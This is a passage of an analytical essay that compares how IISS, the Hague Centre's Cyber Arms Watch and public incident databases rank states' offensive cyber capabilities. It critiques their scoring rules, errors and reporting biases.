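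Published military doctrine adds a little more information. It describes using cyber operations to project power, deter enemies, cause destruction and give British forces more freedom to manoeuvre. It shows that the armed forces have thought about the subject in detail, but the contents of the document IISS presumes to be the most important, on "UK Cyber Doctrine", remain secret.

Evidence from parliamentary committees in 2016 and 2017 shows that the National Offensive Cyber Programme, run jointly by GCHQ and the defence ministry since 2014, had greatly expanded Britain's efforts, with tools for everything from peacetime influence to high-intensity war. The committees also found that GCHQ was doing more hacking into networks, which IISS calls a vital part of an effective offensive capability. In 2020 the programme became part of the National Cyber Force, which puts people from GCHQ, the defence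 ministry, its science laboratory and the Secret Intelligence Service under one commander. IISS considers this arrangement unique and thinks an American equivalent would have to combine the offensive capabilities of Cyber Command, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI.

The documents that Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, leaked in 2013 are the evidence that comes closest to showing skill. IISS judges from them that GCHQ had pioneered offensive techniques since about 2000, particularly for confusing and disrupting international terrorists. The British government neither confirms nor denies their contents. IISS adds, citing a BBC News article, that Britain used its military operations in Afghanistan and elsewhere to test how cyber operations could support a modern war.

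The researchers conclude that the evidence "seems to back" the British government's 2016 claim that Britain is a world leader in offensive cyber alongside the United States.

The verdict may well be right, but IISS was judging whether the government's claim is believable more than measuring capability. Most of the evidence concerns intentions, organisation and money. The notes to the passage on offence cite neither the committees' reports nor any particular leaked document, so a reader cannot easily check the two most informative pieces of evidence. The leaks were also eight years old when IISS published, and the targets IISS mentions were terrorist groups, which do not have the security teams of a large technology company. Still, the researchers could use evidence that the Belfer Center's formula leaves out, and their answer is more believable than its ranking of Britain as 16th for destructive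 capability.

### The United States, China and Russia

IISS put American offence first despite the thin public record, and one strength it named was the ability to carry out "sophisticated, surgical" strikes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021). Stuxnet, which Austin attributes to the United States, is the obvious example. IISS also thought the United States was under tighter political and legal constraints than its adversaries, and that Russia and China had more experience using cyber operations for strategic effect. A commentary in The Washington Times (2021) objected that nobody can know American capabilities without spying on the United States, and that IISS was speculating. Every outsider does face this problem, and it applies at least as much to assessments of China and Russia.

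In passages that Breaking Defense quotes, IISS says Chinese hackers conduct large operations abroad to acquire intellectual property, gain political influence, spy on other states and put tools in place to disrupt an opponent in a future conflict. IISS treats China's record in espionage as proven, but marks the country down for its analysis of the intelligence, which it calls "less mature" than that of the Five Eyes because ideology and the Communist Party's political goals shape it.

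That weakness would matter a lot to a government trying to infer a rival's intentions from stolen emails. It would matter much less to one that had stolen a trained AI model, because running the model requires engineers and computers, not political analysts. The IISS category that covers spying therefore combines skill at stealing files with skill at interpreting them.

IISS judged that Russia's campaigns showed growing technical sophistication, but that Russia did not seem to have prioritised the precise, high-end tools that an intense war would require. This judgement concerns effects operations, and a state can be behind in wartime weapons but still be very good at entering networks quietly. A few months earlier, according to Free Malaysia Today, American officials had discovered that Russia's foreign intelligence service had got into the commerce and Treasury departments through SolarWinds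 software.

### The claim that China was a decade behind

In the study's most widely repeated finding, IISS predicted that China would be unable to match American cyber capabilities for at least ten years. Headlines turned this into a statement that China was ten years behind.

Failing to catch up for ten years is different from being ten years behind. A country that is one year behind its rival and improves at the same speed will still be one year behind a decade later. TelecomTV's *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers* went further and described the United States as at least a decade ahead in both defensive and offensive capabilities. Breaking Defense drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same study, that China would become a highly capable peer competitor over the coming decade.

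Austin told reporters that China had made significant progress since 2014 but nowhere near enough to close the gap, and that "the main reason is the relative standing of the two nations' digital economies".

The first is history. The United States invented much of the technology and has spent 60 or 70 years applying it, with unusually close ties between its universities, companies and defence sector. China closed its universities and persecuted its scientists during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, and Austin thought it was still recovering.

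Austin also compared the size of the two countries' industries. Among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue in 2019, 14 technology and telecoms firms were American and eight were Chinese. Of the 28 others in those sectors, 26 were from close American allies, including seven from Taiwan.

China was also still dependent on American companies such as Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm for core internet technology. According to Austin, President Xi Jinping complained as recently as 2018 that foreign corporations controlled all of China's core technologies. Austin was not impressed by giants such as Alibaba and Tencent, which work in what he called the "easy parts of the information economy".

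Alongside these points about industry, IISS listed poor cyber security, weak education in the relevant subjects and a lack of capable allies.

*The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (Beecroft, 2021) appeared about a week after the study. Nick Beecroft, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, called the IISS assessment a valuable resource but doubted that a comparison at one moment could capture what China was doing. Much Chinese espionage seems to collect data, or secure access to systems, that may only become useful years later. The value of an espionage operation depends on what the spies eventually learn, which outsiders cannot see at the time. China also prefers to act below the level of open confrontation, so a comparison with American strengths may miss China's.

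Beecroft's objection is strongest when it concerns consequences. If China copied personnel records in 2015 and uses them to identify spies in 2030, a ranking made in 2021 will have missed the benefit. The objection is weaker when it concerns skill, since an operation can take years without being difficult. Beecroft also argues more directly that China's record supports a confident judgement that it can steal huge amounts of information and get into protected networks, citing the theft of data on millions of people connected to the American government, the theft of secrets about the F-35 fighter, and the mass break-ins through Microsoft's email software in 2021. IISS would not have disagreed with that judgement, and the ten-year forecast does not contradict it.

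### Whether the reasoning applies to attackers

A strong digital economy could help a country's hackers. It trains skilled people, some of whom will work for the government, and it may give the government's hackers inside knowledge of products that the rest of the world uses.

Alliances are another possible link, and Austin makes the best case for them. An effective attack depends on good intelligence about the target's systems and their weaknesses at a particular moment. Austin gives the example of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. An attacker who studied them on one day in 2006 and returned with a weapon in 2009 might find that the Iranians had changed the software. Someone has to check almost daily, and the United States and its allies can do this better than any single country. The argument is persuasive for sabotage that a government prepares years in advance, but less so for theft, because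 a thief who gets in can copy the files immediately and has no weapon to keep up to date.

IISS's own findings are evidence against a close connection between a state's digital industry and its offensive cyber power. Its researchers list the lack of an industrial base for building and exporting network equipment among Britain's possible weaknesses, and Austin counted only two British firms, BT and Vodafone, among the large technology and telecoms companies. Yet they judge Britain a world leader in offence. This may be because Britain, unlike China, can draw on the strength of its American ally, but in that case a state's own digital economy is a poor guide to its offensive cyber power.

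Dependence on foreign technology is not obviously a handicap for an attacker either, since anyone can buy a widely used product and study it for flaws. China relied on Microsoft, yet suspected Chinese state-backed hackers broke into organisations through Microsoft's email software.

China has also improved its offence in ways that don't require a lead in industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report for the US Congress, credits the reorganisation of China's cyber policymaking institutions, the development of sophisticated offensive capabilities, and industrial-scale theft of intellectual property. It also points to a rule that companies and researchers must report software vulnerabilities to the Chinese government before making them public, which gives the government early knowledge of unfixed flaws. Only a year after IISS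 made its forecast, the commission concluded that China's activities had become stealthier, more agile and more dangerous to the United States.

Weak defences, the other main reason for China's place in Tier Two, matter even less to the question. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, agreed with many of IISS's conclusions but doubted that poor security would hold China and Russia back much. He said both countries need good defences less urgently than open Western economies do, because criminal gangs in Russia attack the West and nobody does the same in reverse. A year before the IISS study, *The Strategic Implications of China's Weak Cyber Defences* (Austin, 2020) made a related argument about war, that China has far less incentive than the United States to fight a campaign in which victory depends on cyber defence.

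IISS judged that to reach Tier One, Russia would have to improve its security, win a larger share of the digital market and probably develop better offensive tools for its military. For China, the South China Morning Post lists IISS's requirements as a cyber-industrial complex on the American scale, much better education and an ability to work with allies. The list does not include offence, which suggests that IISS did not regard China's offensive capability as the main obstacle.

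The ten-year forecast is therefore about national cyber power as a whole, and it gives almost no reason to think that Chinese intruders were ten years less skilled than American ones. Dutch military intelligence has since judged the two countries equal in offence, according to *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

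### The 2022 study of campaigns

After studying the foundations of cyber power, IISS examined ten offensive campaigns by the United States, Russia and China in *Great-Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* (2022). It concluded that the three countries' leaders had yet to show much confidence in the strategic potential of such operations, but warned that the future might be as bad as the most serious predictions.

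The IISS chapter on China, *China's Cyber Influencing and Interference*, covers campaigns against Taiwan's pro-independence party, the Uighur minority and rival claimants to islands in the South China Sea. The researchers use "offensive" to mean sabotage and influence, which they distinguish from espionage. They found a great deal of espionage and very little sabotage. Between 2018 and 2020, for example, hackers got into at least ten Taiwanese government agencies and about 6,000 officials' email accounts. The clearest case of disruption they list against Taiwan is a May 2020 attack that left a state-owned oil refiner unable to process electronic payments. They concluded that China had used offensive operations far less extensively in the South China Sea than Russia had against Ukraine.

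The espionage described in the same chapter suggests that China is a stronger cyber power than that conclusion alone implies. One hacking group that IISS counts as based in China had, since 2014, penetrated military networks in Taiwan and the Philippines that have no connection to the internet. Such networks are harder to penetrate than a ministry's email. IISS notes that most security companies do not directly attribute such groups to the Chinese government, and that the evidence for a link is the groups' choice of targets.

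The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is thin. Most of it comes from the American government and American companies, which usually publish only what suits their political or commercial purposes. No Chinese journalists report on their own country's operations as American ones do, and no retired Chinese officials have written significant memoirs on the subject. The evidence about spying on Uighurs is much more detailed than that about government targets, because several security companies worked closely with the activists. Governments and companies that prefer to keep quiet about a break-in leave much less public evidence, so studies of this kind probably have the least information about the victims with the most to hide.

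### Ten more countries

The second volume of the net assessment, published in 2023, applied the same seven categories and three tiers to Brazil, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None of them reached Tier One, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

Germany and the Netherlands came out strongest. IISS credited their place in the global digital economy, their leadership in international affairs and their membership of NATO and the EU. It also found gaps in their core intelligence capability and offensive operations, but judged that partnerships with countries such as the United States made up for them. Counting allies' help is reasonable in an assessment of national power, but it makes the results less suited to ranking offensive capability, because both countries did well partly despite their weaknesses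 in offence.

Different factors limit the other states' rankings. Estonia and Singapore have exemplary defences but modest intelligence capabilities and too little industry and personnel of their own. Turkey does not lead the world in any of the seven categories, so it falls in Tier Three under the IISS rule. Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa face few external threats and have prioritised digitalising their economies over building up intelligence capabilities.

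Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the most interesting cases for offensive power. Both use cyber tools for surveillance, and IISS notes that they are rich enough to buy cyber services from abroad. Iasiello had raised this possibility in 2021, noting that firms such as the now defunct Hacking Team sold offensive tools to governments. A state that can buy what it needs may become a capable attacker much faster than its universities and industry would suggest.

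IISS describes these assessments as snapshots. The 2021 volume is now more than five years old, and its tiers predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The Cyber Power Matrix

IISS planned a resource that it could keep up to date, and in October 2024 it released a trial version of its Cyber Power Matrix, an interactive online platform that collects information on state activity in cyberspace since 2001. For *Redefining state influence in cyberspace*, Naicker (2024) interviewed Virpratap Vikram Singh, an IISS research fellow, about the platform. It began as an in-house data collection. It sorts state activity into three layers: physical, logical and virtual. The physical layer includes the undersea cables that carry most international internet traffic, so a state can appear in the data for laying or cutting a cable as well as for hacking.

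Singh describes the matrix as a tool for following states' activities and mentions no scores or tiers, so despite its name it does not seem to rank them. One of Singh's early observations from the data is that Western states increasingly use public attribution of cyber operations to build alliances. If so, the number of operations that governments publicly attribute to a state depends partly on diplomacy, and it can rise even if the state has not become more active.

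IISS intended to launch the full version in 2025. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a full launch, so the tiers of 2021 and 2023 remain the closest thing IISS has to a ranking.

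## The Cyber Arms Watch: what states declare and what others believe

The Belfer Center and IISS treat attack as one of several parts of cyber power. In May 2022 the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, published *The Cyber Arms Watch* (Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues, 2022), an index of offensive capabilities alone. It gives each of 60 states two scores from 0 to 5. The declared score measures how much a government discloses about its offensive capabilities, and the perceived score measures what outsiders believe it can do.

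Faesen and colleagues built the index to encourage openness, not to find the best attackers. According to HCSS's *Cyber Arms Watch* page, cyber arms control is roughly where nuclear arms control was in the 1950s, because governments have no shared idea of what a cyber weapon is and must guess at each other's strength. The team worries that such guesses could lead to war by accident. They added the perceived score as a check on what governments declare, because a government that declares nothing may still have a large programme.

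### The two scales

| Level | Declared score | Perceived score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No official sign of an offensive capability | No ambition to have one |
| 1 | The government says it wants one | The state has obtained or used spyware |
| 2 | Officials or approved press reports give some details, but no official document confirms them | The state is working on getting offensive capabilities |
| 3 | A national strategy or similar document mentions an existing capability | The state has launched some form of effects operation, or is able to |
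| 4 | A defence strategy or similar document describes the command structure, missions and conditions for use | The state has made offensive capabilities part of its armed forces and uses them for strategic ends, including deterrence |
| 5 | A defence strategy or similar document also covers types of effect, units, staff, budget and methods | The state has launched several successful effects operations and has proved that it can destroy enemy systems |

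The researchers looked for public sources on each state and gave each source a level. The declared score is based on official material, such as strategies, military manuals, laws and interviews with officials, and on government-approved press reports. The perceived score is based on other governments' accusations, indictments, sanctions, leaked documents, news reports, and studies by security companies and think tanks.

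A state's score is the level of its single highest-rated source, and the rest of the evidence has no effect on it. A few sources have half levels, which is how Canada gets a perceived score of 2.5. The team then subtracts one score from the other:

transparency score = declared score − perceived score

A negative result suggests that a state can do more than it admits, while a positive result suggests that its government has described more capability than outsiders have seen evidence of.

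Keeping the declared and perceived scores separate avoids one problem with the Belfer index, in which a government's silence lowers its rank. In the Cyber Arms Watch, a government can say nothing and still have a perceived score of 5.

### Results for the United States, Russia and Brazil

Seven states have a perceived score of 5. The table shows them along with four others.

| State | Declared | Perceived | Difference | Label |
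|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 5 | 0 | Transparent and high capability |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 5 | −1 | Somewhat transparent and high capability |
| China | 3 | 5 | −2 | Untransparent |
| Israel | 3 | 5 | −2 | Untransparent |
| Iran | 0 | 5 | −5 | Very untransparent |
| North Korea | 0 | 5 | −5 | Very untransparent |
| Russia | 0 | 5 | −5 | Very untransparent |
| France | 4 | 4 | 0 | Transparent and high capability |
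| Armenia | 0 | 3 | −3 | Untransparent |
| Brazil | 5 | 3 | 2 | Higher declared capability |
| Germany | 3 | 2 | 1 | Higher declared capability |

The United States scores 5 for declared capability and 5 for perceived capability, a difference of 0. The Cyber Arms Watch found far more official documents about US capabilities than about any other state's. Russia scores 0 − 5 = −5, the lowest possible result, because the researchers found no official acknowledgement of an offensive capability that outsiders rate at the maximum.

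Brazil scores 5 − 3 = 2. Its declared score of 5 depends on one document, a cyberwarfare manual that the Brazilian army published in 2017, which describes the command structure, the units and the types of attack. Without the manual, its declared score would be 4, based on a military doctrine from 2014. The score of 5 puts Brazil level with the United States on declared capability, although nobody has publicly attributed an offensive operation to Brazil.

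Even Brazil's perceived score of 3, which is based on two sources, looks too high. One is a 2014 study of Brazilian spending on military cyber capabilities, which seems to fit Level 2 better because it describes a state still building them. The other is a 2018 briefing that includes speculation about El Machete, a hacking group whose choice of targets would suit Brazilian interests. Under the index's own rules, a group without an established link to a government should not affect any state's score. With a perceived score of 2, Brazil would have a difference of 3, the largest positive difference in the index.

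### Mistakes in the table

The published table gives Austria a declared score of 3, a perceived score of 2 and a difference of 0, when the difference should be 1. The team probably raised the declared score from 2 to 3 late and forgot to update the difference. The summary in Austria's country profile uses the Level 2 wording for declared capability, but one of the sources listed below it, a page on the Austrian army's website, has a score of 3.

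The table also lists only 58 of the 60 states. Ethiopia and Japan are missing, although the text gives Japan a 0 on both scales.

The team added the "high capability" and "low capability" labels because Japan and the United States both have a difference of 0, and it wanted to distinguish a state that is open about a large programme from one with nothing to disclose. But it applied the labels inconsistently. Norway and South Korea both have a perceived score of 3, yet Norway is in the high group and South Korea is in the low one. South Korea's declared score is one point lower than Norway's, which shouldn't affect a judgement about capability.

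### Why a difference of zero is hard to interpret

Subtracting the perceived score from the declared score makes sense only if the same number means the same thing on both scales, and it often doesn't. Suppose a government announces that it wants an offensive capability, and outsiders agree that it is working on one. The government has been honest, but it gets a declared score of 1 and a perceived score of 2, which gives it a transparency score of −1. Malaysia, New Zealand, Singapore and South Africa have these scores.

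The top levels of the two scales also measure different things. A declared 5 requires detailed publications about forces and methods, while a perceived 5 requires successful attacks. A government could publish its doctrine, budget and units, deny every operation that others attribute to it, and still be rated perfectly transparent. The United States scores 5 on both scales, which shows that it is open about how it organises its cyber forces but doesn't establish whether it is open about what they have done.

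### Spying at the bottom of the scale

Levels 3 to 5 of the perceived score cover effects operations. Faesen and colleagues include espionage at Level 1 on the grounds that it often comes before an attack and can be an early sign of a wider capability, though they do not consider it an offensive effect in itself.

This makes the perceived score close to useless for anyone studying cyber theft. If a country's intelligence service could secretly copy files from any company in the world but never damaged anything, the country would get a 1 for this under the index's rules. Bahrain also has a 1, because it bought spyware from foreign companies.

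Crude disruption raises a country's score in the Cyber Arms Watch. Armenia has a 3 and Germany a 2, though few people would conclude that Armenia has the better hackers. Armenia's score is based mainly on news reports from 2020 that it and Azerbaijan had flooded each other's websites with junk traffic and spread disinformation through automated accounts.

The researchers did not always follow their own rule about espionage. They gave a 1 to leaked documents showing that Australia had tapped the Indonesian president's phone, but a 3 to several cases of Chinese spying, including the 2021 break-ins through Microsoft's email software and the theft of personal data from Equifax, an American credit agency. They also gave a 5 to the Council on Foreign Relations' list, which by February 2022 attributed more than 150 operations to China. That score seems to reflect the number of operations, which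 does not show that any of them destroyed anything. According to the index's own summary, most reports about China concern espionage. China may well deserve a 5 for other reasons.

### How Iran draws level with the United States

Iran and the United States both have a perceived score of 5, but IISS put the United States in a tier of its own and judged that Iran lacked the means for sophisticated operations. The scoring rule accounts for much of this disagreement.

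Suppose 40 of 50 sources on State A describe successful, destructive operations against difficult targets. Of 50 sources on State B, 49 describe simple attacks and one reports that the state has destroyed an enemy's systems several times. Both states score 5 because the index uses only the highest-scoring source for each, whereas an average would separate them.

The definition of Level 5 mentions success and destruction but not the difficulty of the target, so a few successful attacks on poorly defended companies could be enough to reach it. Because 5 is the maximum, a country that went on to sabotage the best-protected facilities in the world would have the same score.

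The rule also makes scores slow to fall, because evidence never expires and a strong claim in an old report outweighs any number of weaker recent ones. Argentina's perceived score of 2, for example, comes from a 2011 study of countries that planned to set up cyberwarfare organisations. The team found nothing more recent on whether Argentina had made progress.

Each additional source gives a state another chance at a high rating, so more coverage can raise its perceived score but not lower it. China has the most sources for its perceived score. It is also a very active attacker, so the coverage is warranted, but a state that journalists ignore has fewer chances to reach a 5.

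### The limitations that the team reports

Faesen and colleagues acknowledge most of the index's weaknesses. Their sources are disproportionately Western, and Western governments and security companies report on their adversaries much more than on each other. The team says this raises the perceived scores of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It presumably also lowers those of Western states that hide their operations well, which may partly explain why Germany and the Netherlands score only 2.

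Secrecy limits this index as it does the others, and the team says the public record shows only a small part of the whole. The problem is worse for espionage than for disruption, because the victim of a disruptive attack can usually see that something has stopped working.

Many governments also use euphemisms such as "active defence" for an offensive capability, or leave it unclear whether they have one or only plan to. The researchers counted only direct references and recorded the vaguer ones without scoring them. This is sensible for an index of openness, but a low declared score may reflect a government's choice of words. China's 2016 cyber security strategy, which uses the phrase "actively defending", scores 0. China's declared score of 3 comes from editions of a military text, *The Science of Military Strategy*, that discuss offensive operations directly.

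States disagree on what counts as an attack. Western governments think mainly about damage to systems and data, while Russia and China also include the content of information and its influence on people. Language also made the research harder. The Cyber Arms Watch team searched in English and then in local languages, with help from native speakers and translation software, and acknowledges that some translations may be wrong.

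The index counts hackers who work unofficially for a government only if the government directs or sponsors them. Faesen and colleagues describe Russia as often tolerating criminal groups without directing them. Excluding such groups cannot affect Russia's score, which is already 5, but it could hide the strength of a less prominent state that does the same.

### How the team compares its index with others

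Faesen and colleagues say the Cyber Arms Watch differs from the Belfer and IISS assessments in two ways. It covers only offence, without diplomacy or the economy, and its "main purpose is to provide insight into transparency, not the quality" of a state's offensive programme. To measure quality, as the other two try to do, they would want to add budgets, staff, tools, legal mandates and the maturity of institutions.

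The Cyber Arms Watch is the only one of the three indices devoted to offence, but it states that it does not measure how good states are at offence. Its perceived score is still useful as a rough record of which states have a public reputation for disruptive attacks, though it cannot rank the states within that group.

The three are not fully independent either. The Cyber Arms Watch's evidence on Canada includes IISS's judgement that Canadian offensive capabilities were still at an early stage, which Faesen and colleagues rated as Level 2. Like the Belfer team, they use the Council on Foreign Relations' list. They recorded the Belfer rankings in their database but left them out of the scores because the rankings came without supporting data about individual states' offensive capabilities.

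### Why some governments talk and others don't

A state's declared score reflects a political decision about how much to disclose. According to *Licence to Operate*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, most states keep quiet because they fear that openness would help their opponents or commit them to red lines. Faesen and colleagues add that some states run offensive operations while criticising public discussion of them as the militarisation of a peaceful domain. China strenuously denied having official cyber forces until 2015.

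Governments may discuss their offensive cyber capabilities to win public support or deter enemies. Britain published a guide to its offensive cyber operations in 2023, and RUSI argues that it should say more, since public support would give its National Cyber Force more freedom to act. The guide concedes, however, that there is limited evidence that cyber operations are a main contributor to deterrence. States have an incentive to sound strong if they hope to deter others, and to sound weak or say nothing if they rely on stealth, so neither the declared score nor the gap between the scores is a good measure of skill.

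### Later use and the seven-level version

The EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's think tank for foreign and security policy, used the index within months. *A Language of Power?* (Pawlak and Delerue, 2022), its study of European cyber defence, reprinted the index as a chart. The study listed the United States, France and Australia as the most transparent states with high declared capabilities, and Russia, North Korea and Iran as the least transparent. HCSS intended the index for this purpose. But the chart labels 0 on both scales as "No offensive cyber capabilities", which is wrong for the declared score. Taken literally, the label would imply that Russia, with a declared score of 0, has no such capabilities.

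HCSS has since revised the scales. A version with seven levels, from 0 to 6, appears in *Cyber Transparency Value Chain* (2024), its joint report with the CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation that studies the harm from cyberattacks. On both scales, Level 1 now means that a state wants or is developing an offensive capability, so a state that is open about being at this stage no longer loses a point. Level 2 is for emerging capabilities. Levels 3 and 4 cover tactical use by military units, and Levels 5 and 6 cover strategic use, such as by a national cyber command.

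A perceived level of 6 requires specific details of strategic operations linked to the state. A state can reach 5 without any attributed operation if outsiders believe that its armed forces have integrated cyber capabilities at the strategic level. It can also reach 5 by developing certain kinds of spyware and using them against foreign targets for strategic purposes, so spying counts for much more than it did in 2022. But most of the higher levels still refer to the armed forces, so it is unclear how to rate a state whose best hackers work for a civilian intelligence agency.

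Scores from the two versions are not comparable. In 2022, a perceived score of 5 meant several successful attacks, but a state can now score 5 without any. The 2024 report includes the new scale but no new table of results. HCSS shows the results on an interactive map.

The revision also narrowed the evidence by language. HCSS and the CyberPeace Institute write that HCSS analyses only material available in English, and ask for money to cover more languages and publish yearly updates. HCSS has separately added data from the consultancy PwC and the security company Volexity, and has announced work on a feature to track attacks between states.

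## Counting known state operations

The Belfer Center and HCSS take some of their evidence from public lists of known operations. Such a list can also be turned into a ranking by counting the entries for each state. GZERO Media (2019), for example, charted the main offenders since 2006 and found that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea accounted for three-quarters of all major attacks. But such a ranking includes only what outsiders have noticed, and they notice much more about some states than others.

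### Four databases

Both indices use the *Cyber Operations Tracker* compiled by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). It lists operations since 2005 that CFR's staff suspect were state-sponsored, including spying, sabotage, destruction of data, floods of junk traffic, defaced websites and doxing (publishing someone's private information to harm them). The staff started with older lists and have added cases from governments, security companies and the news. When the tracker launched in 2017, it had nearly 200 incidents and 16 suspected sponsors. The number of suspected sponsors has since reached 34, and Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022* shows how fast the list grew. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77% of the operations. The timeline on the tracker's page ends in 2023, but Segal and Fendorf's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*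 adds cases that became public as late as June 2024.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) keeps a list of cyber incidents since 2006. It takes suggestions by email and adds incidents whenever it learns of them, so the list has no fixed size. A 2016 version of *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* conceded that "significance is in the eye of the beholder". That version used the same criteria as the Belfer Center's count of "high-impact" attacks. GZERO Media's chart also uses these criteria, so its three-quarters figure is probably a tally of the CSIS list. The 2025 version describes its focus as state actions, espionage and attacks with losses above $1 million.

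*The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn) reviews 13 datasets and judges the CFR and CSIS lists unsuited to statistical comparison. Both lists describe events in prose instead of coding them on a standard scheme, and favour strategically important cases over complete coverage.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is more systematic. The University of Heidelberg leads it with partners in Austria, Germany and Estonia, and the German and Danish foreign ministries fund it. Software searches for new cases every day and human coders classify them. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, drawn from more than 220 sources. The codebook, EuRepoC (2023), requires an incident to have affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the victim's systems, and so restricts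 the entry of failed attempts. The database is still growing. Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026) report 162 new operations for the second quarter of 2026, 9% below the long-term average.

Political scientists built the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID) to study conflict between pairs of rival states. Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and three co-authors presented version 2.0 in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. This version has 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, up from 266 in the previous one. Each incident needs a news article and a technical report. Several people collect the data, and the team leaders then check the entries for consistency. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States are the most active states in the dataset. It leaves out crime and, because it covers only rivals, any spying between friendly states.

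These rules make the totals impossible to compare. EuRepoC adds more operations in an average year than DCID contains for two decades, largely because it also covers criminals, activists and unidentified attackers. In the last quarter of 2025, it linked only 23% of its new cases to a state or a group working with one. Riedel and Runge evaluated public datasets for use in forecasting and found EuRepoC the most suitable for studying politically motivated attacks on states.

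The databases also count in different units. In DCID, one operation can include many separate attacks, so a campaign that breaks into hundreds of companies may add no more to a state's total than a single break-in.

### From an operation to an entry

An operation has to pass several steps before it adds to a state's count. The hackers carry it out, somebody detects it, somebody discloses it, an investigator attributes it to a state, and a coder enters it in the database. The expected count is the number of operations multiplied by the share that survives each step:

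recorded operations = operations × share detected × share disclosed × share attributed × share entered

Each share applies only to the operations left after the previous step. In the invented example below, State A's hackers are stealthy and State B's are clumsy.

| Step | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers carry out the operations | 200 | 60 |
| Somebody detects them | 20 (10%) | 30 (50%) |
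| Somebody discloses them | 8 (40%) | 18 (60%) |
| An investigator names the state | 4 (50%) | 12 (67%) |
| A coder enters them | 3 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

State A runs more than three times as many operations as State B but has a third as many entries in the database. Each of B's operations has a 15% chance of being recorded, compared with 1.5% for each of A's, so A would need to run 600 operations to have as many entries as B has from 60.

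The example also shows why a rising count is hard to interpret. If security companies get better at spotting A's methods and detect 20% of its operations instead of 10%, A's count doubles to six even though its hackers have done nothing different.

Nobody knows what share of operations goes undetected. The steps after detection leave some evidence, and many operations drop out of the count at attribution. *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) covers the 207 operations that EuRepoC added in the last quarter of 2025, 47% of which had no attributed perpetrator.

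The problem is worse for espionage. In that quarter, EuRepoC recorded 16 espionage operations by Chinese actors and four by Russian ones, but also 39 pure espionage operations that nobody had attributed. If Russia had carried out 12 of those 39, it would have matched China's count. There is no particular reason to think it did, but China's four-to-one lead is much less certain than it looks.

Attribution can also be late or wrong. CFR cites the 2015 hack of the French broadcaster TV5 Monde. A group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate seemed responsible at first, but months later it emerged that French intelligence suspected Russia. Germany did not blame Russian military intelligence for an August 2024 attack on its air traffic control company until December 2025. A count made between those dates would have missed the attack or listed the attacker as unknown.

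Political decisions also affect the count. According to *Cyber and digital technologies*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), more states began publicly naming alleged perpetrators in 2025. That December, US indictments described NoName057(16), a group that floods websites with junk traffic, as a project approved by the Russian state. A researcher classifying incidents who accepts this description could move a long series of crude attacks from the activists' total to Russia's.

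Some operations enter the databases years after they began. In late 2025, for example, EuRepoC added a campaign in which a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security had been spying on Russia's technology sector since at least 2022. The most recent years in any of these databases are therefore incomplete, and quiet operations probably take the longest to appear.

### What security companies choose to publish

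Private companies detect many of the known state operations. In EuRepoC's data for late 2025, they identified more than 80% of the Chinese cases. These companies sell protection, so they mostly look at the networks of organisations that can pay for it, and they publish only part of what they find.

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, tested how this affects the public record. They argue that free public reports are mainly advertising. A company can't easily prove that its product works, but it can demonstrate its skill by analysing an impressive attack. An operation should therefore be most likely to appear in a report if it used a new method, hit a prominent victim and came from a notorious attacker. Most of the companies are in North America, so the attackers that most interest their customers should be America's adversaries.

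The team collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. They recorded the victims, countries and suspected perpetrator in each report. Of the companies' reports, 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 made such attacks their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

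The difference in suspected perpetrators matters more for rankings. When the companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named those three in only six of 17. They attributed the other 11 to Ethiopia, Mexico, Kazakhstan and four Gulf states, none of which the companies named as a perpetrator in their reports on civil society.

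The same pattern appeared in the companies' reporting on APT28, a hacking group that belongs to Russian military intelligence. Only 15 of their 57 reports on the group mentioned civil society. Yet Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's campaigns, nearly as much as governments at 24%.

The study doesn't provide a correction factor for any index. Seventeen attributed cases are very few, and the independent centres have their own bias because they set out to study threats to civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that counting reports cannot prove that commercial motives caused the gap. China, Russia and Iran may well be the main offenders. Still, the comparison shows that a different group of investigators found a noticeably different set of attackers.

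The bias in victims makes investigators more likely to look into a break-in at a large technology company than one against an activist, because security firms want rich, prominent customers. They may still keep the break-in private if the customer prefers, and may be slow to name a state that few of their readers regard as an enemy.

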